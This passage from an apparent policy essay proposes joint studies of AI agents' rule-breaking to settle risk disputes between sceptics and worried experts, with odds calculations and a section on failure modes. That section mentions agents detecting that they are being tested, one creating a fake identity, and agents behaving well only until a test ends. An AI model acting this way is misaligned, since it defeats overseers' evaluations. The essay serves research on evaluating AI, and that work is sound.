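The second step builds on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment, in which argument alone hardly moved either side. Each side needs its own list of predictions, because the two groups' cruxes often differed. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* represent similarly opposed views, and the two sides have since written a joint document, though they did not have to specify what evidence would prove them wrong.

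The 2023 estimates also give an idea of how strong the evidence would have to be. A state accepts the measure described earlier if it puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% or more. Suppose a study gives an alarming result 95% of the time if AI is dangerous and 5% if it is safe. An alarming result then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a reassuring one divides them by 19.

| Group | Before the study | After an alarming result | After a reassuring result |
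|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 2.2% | 0.006% |
| Worried | 20% | 83% | 1.3% |

The two groups would agree with each other on the decision after either result. An alarming result would widen the gap between their estimates in percentage points, but both would accept the measure. If the study were right only 90% of the time, neither group would change its decision.

Studies of AI agents' rule-breaking are unlikely to predict catastrophe with 95% reliability. Governments could therefore agree that an alarming result would trigger cheaper measures, such as mandatory incident reports. Sceptics would accept a measure that cost a quarter as much if they put the risk at 0.5%, and an alarming result from a study that was right 85% of the time would raise their estimate to at least that level.

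### Where it could fail

Companies and governments may still fear leaks. Starting with downloadable models avoids most of the problem, but the most worrying behaviour may appear first in unreleased models. The OpenAI investigation is encouraging because it let outsiders in for several days and still produced a public report. But all three investigators came from American organisations, and OpenAI or the US government might not have allowed a Chinese scientist to take part. For unreleased models, each government might have to send its own team to companies in its own country, and both teams would follow the same written method. The governments would then have to trust each other's reports, which is a weaker check than the nuclear arrangement in which each side brought instruments to the other's test site.

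Models also change before studies of them finish, as Anthropic found with its long laboratory trial on biological weapons. The team could test several generations of a model and publish the trend, which would stay useful longer than results for the newest one alone. Incident investigations can be quick. METR published its findings on 26 August, less than two months after the period the panel examined.

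A harder problem is that agents may recognise when they are being tested. In the network's third round, testers found at least seven cases in English alone in which an agent seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. One created a fake identity while advising that people use such simulations responsibly. Sceptics could say it did so only because it recognised that nobody would be harmed, and worried experts could say a cleverer agent would behave well until the test was over. More realistic tools would help, and so would records from ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. But few of those records would have a known correct answer, so the two groups might interpret them differently.

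Finally, the dispute may stem more from experts' worldviews than from data. No experiment on today's agents can show whether the 2023 sceptics were right to distrust long chains of reasoning about the future, and the institute expected even its best questions to narrow the gap only a little. A joint study is therefore a poor way to make experts agree about extinction, but it has a better chance of settling what caused a particular incident and whether a particular safeguard works. Governments could promise in advance to act on those answers.
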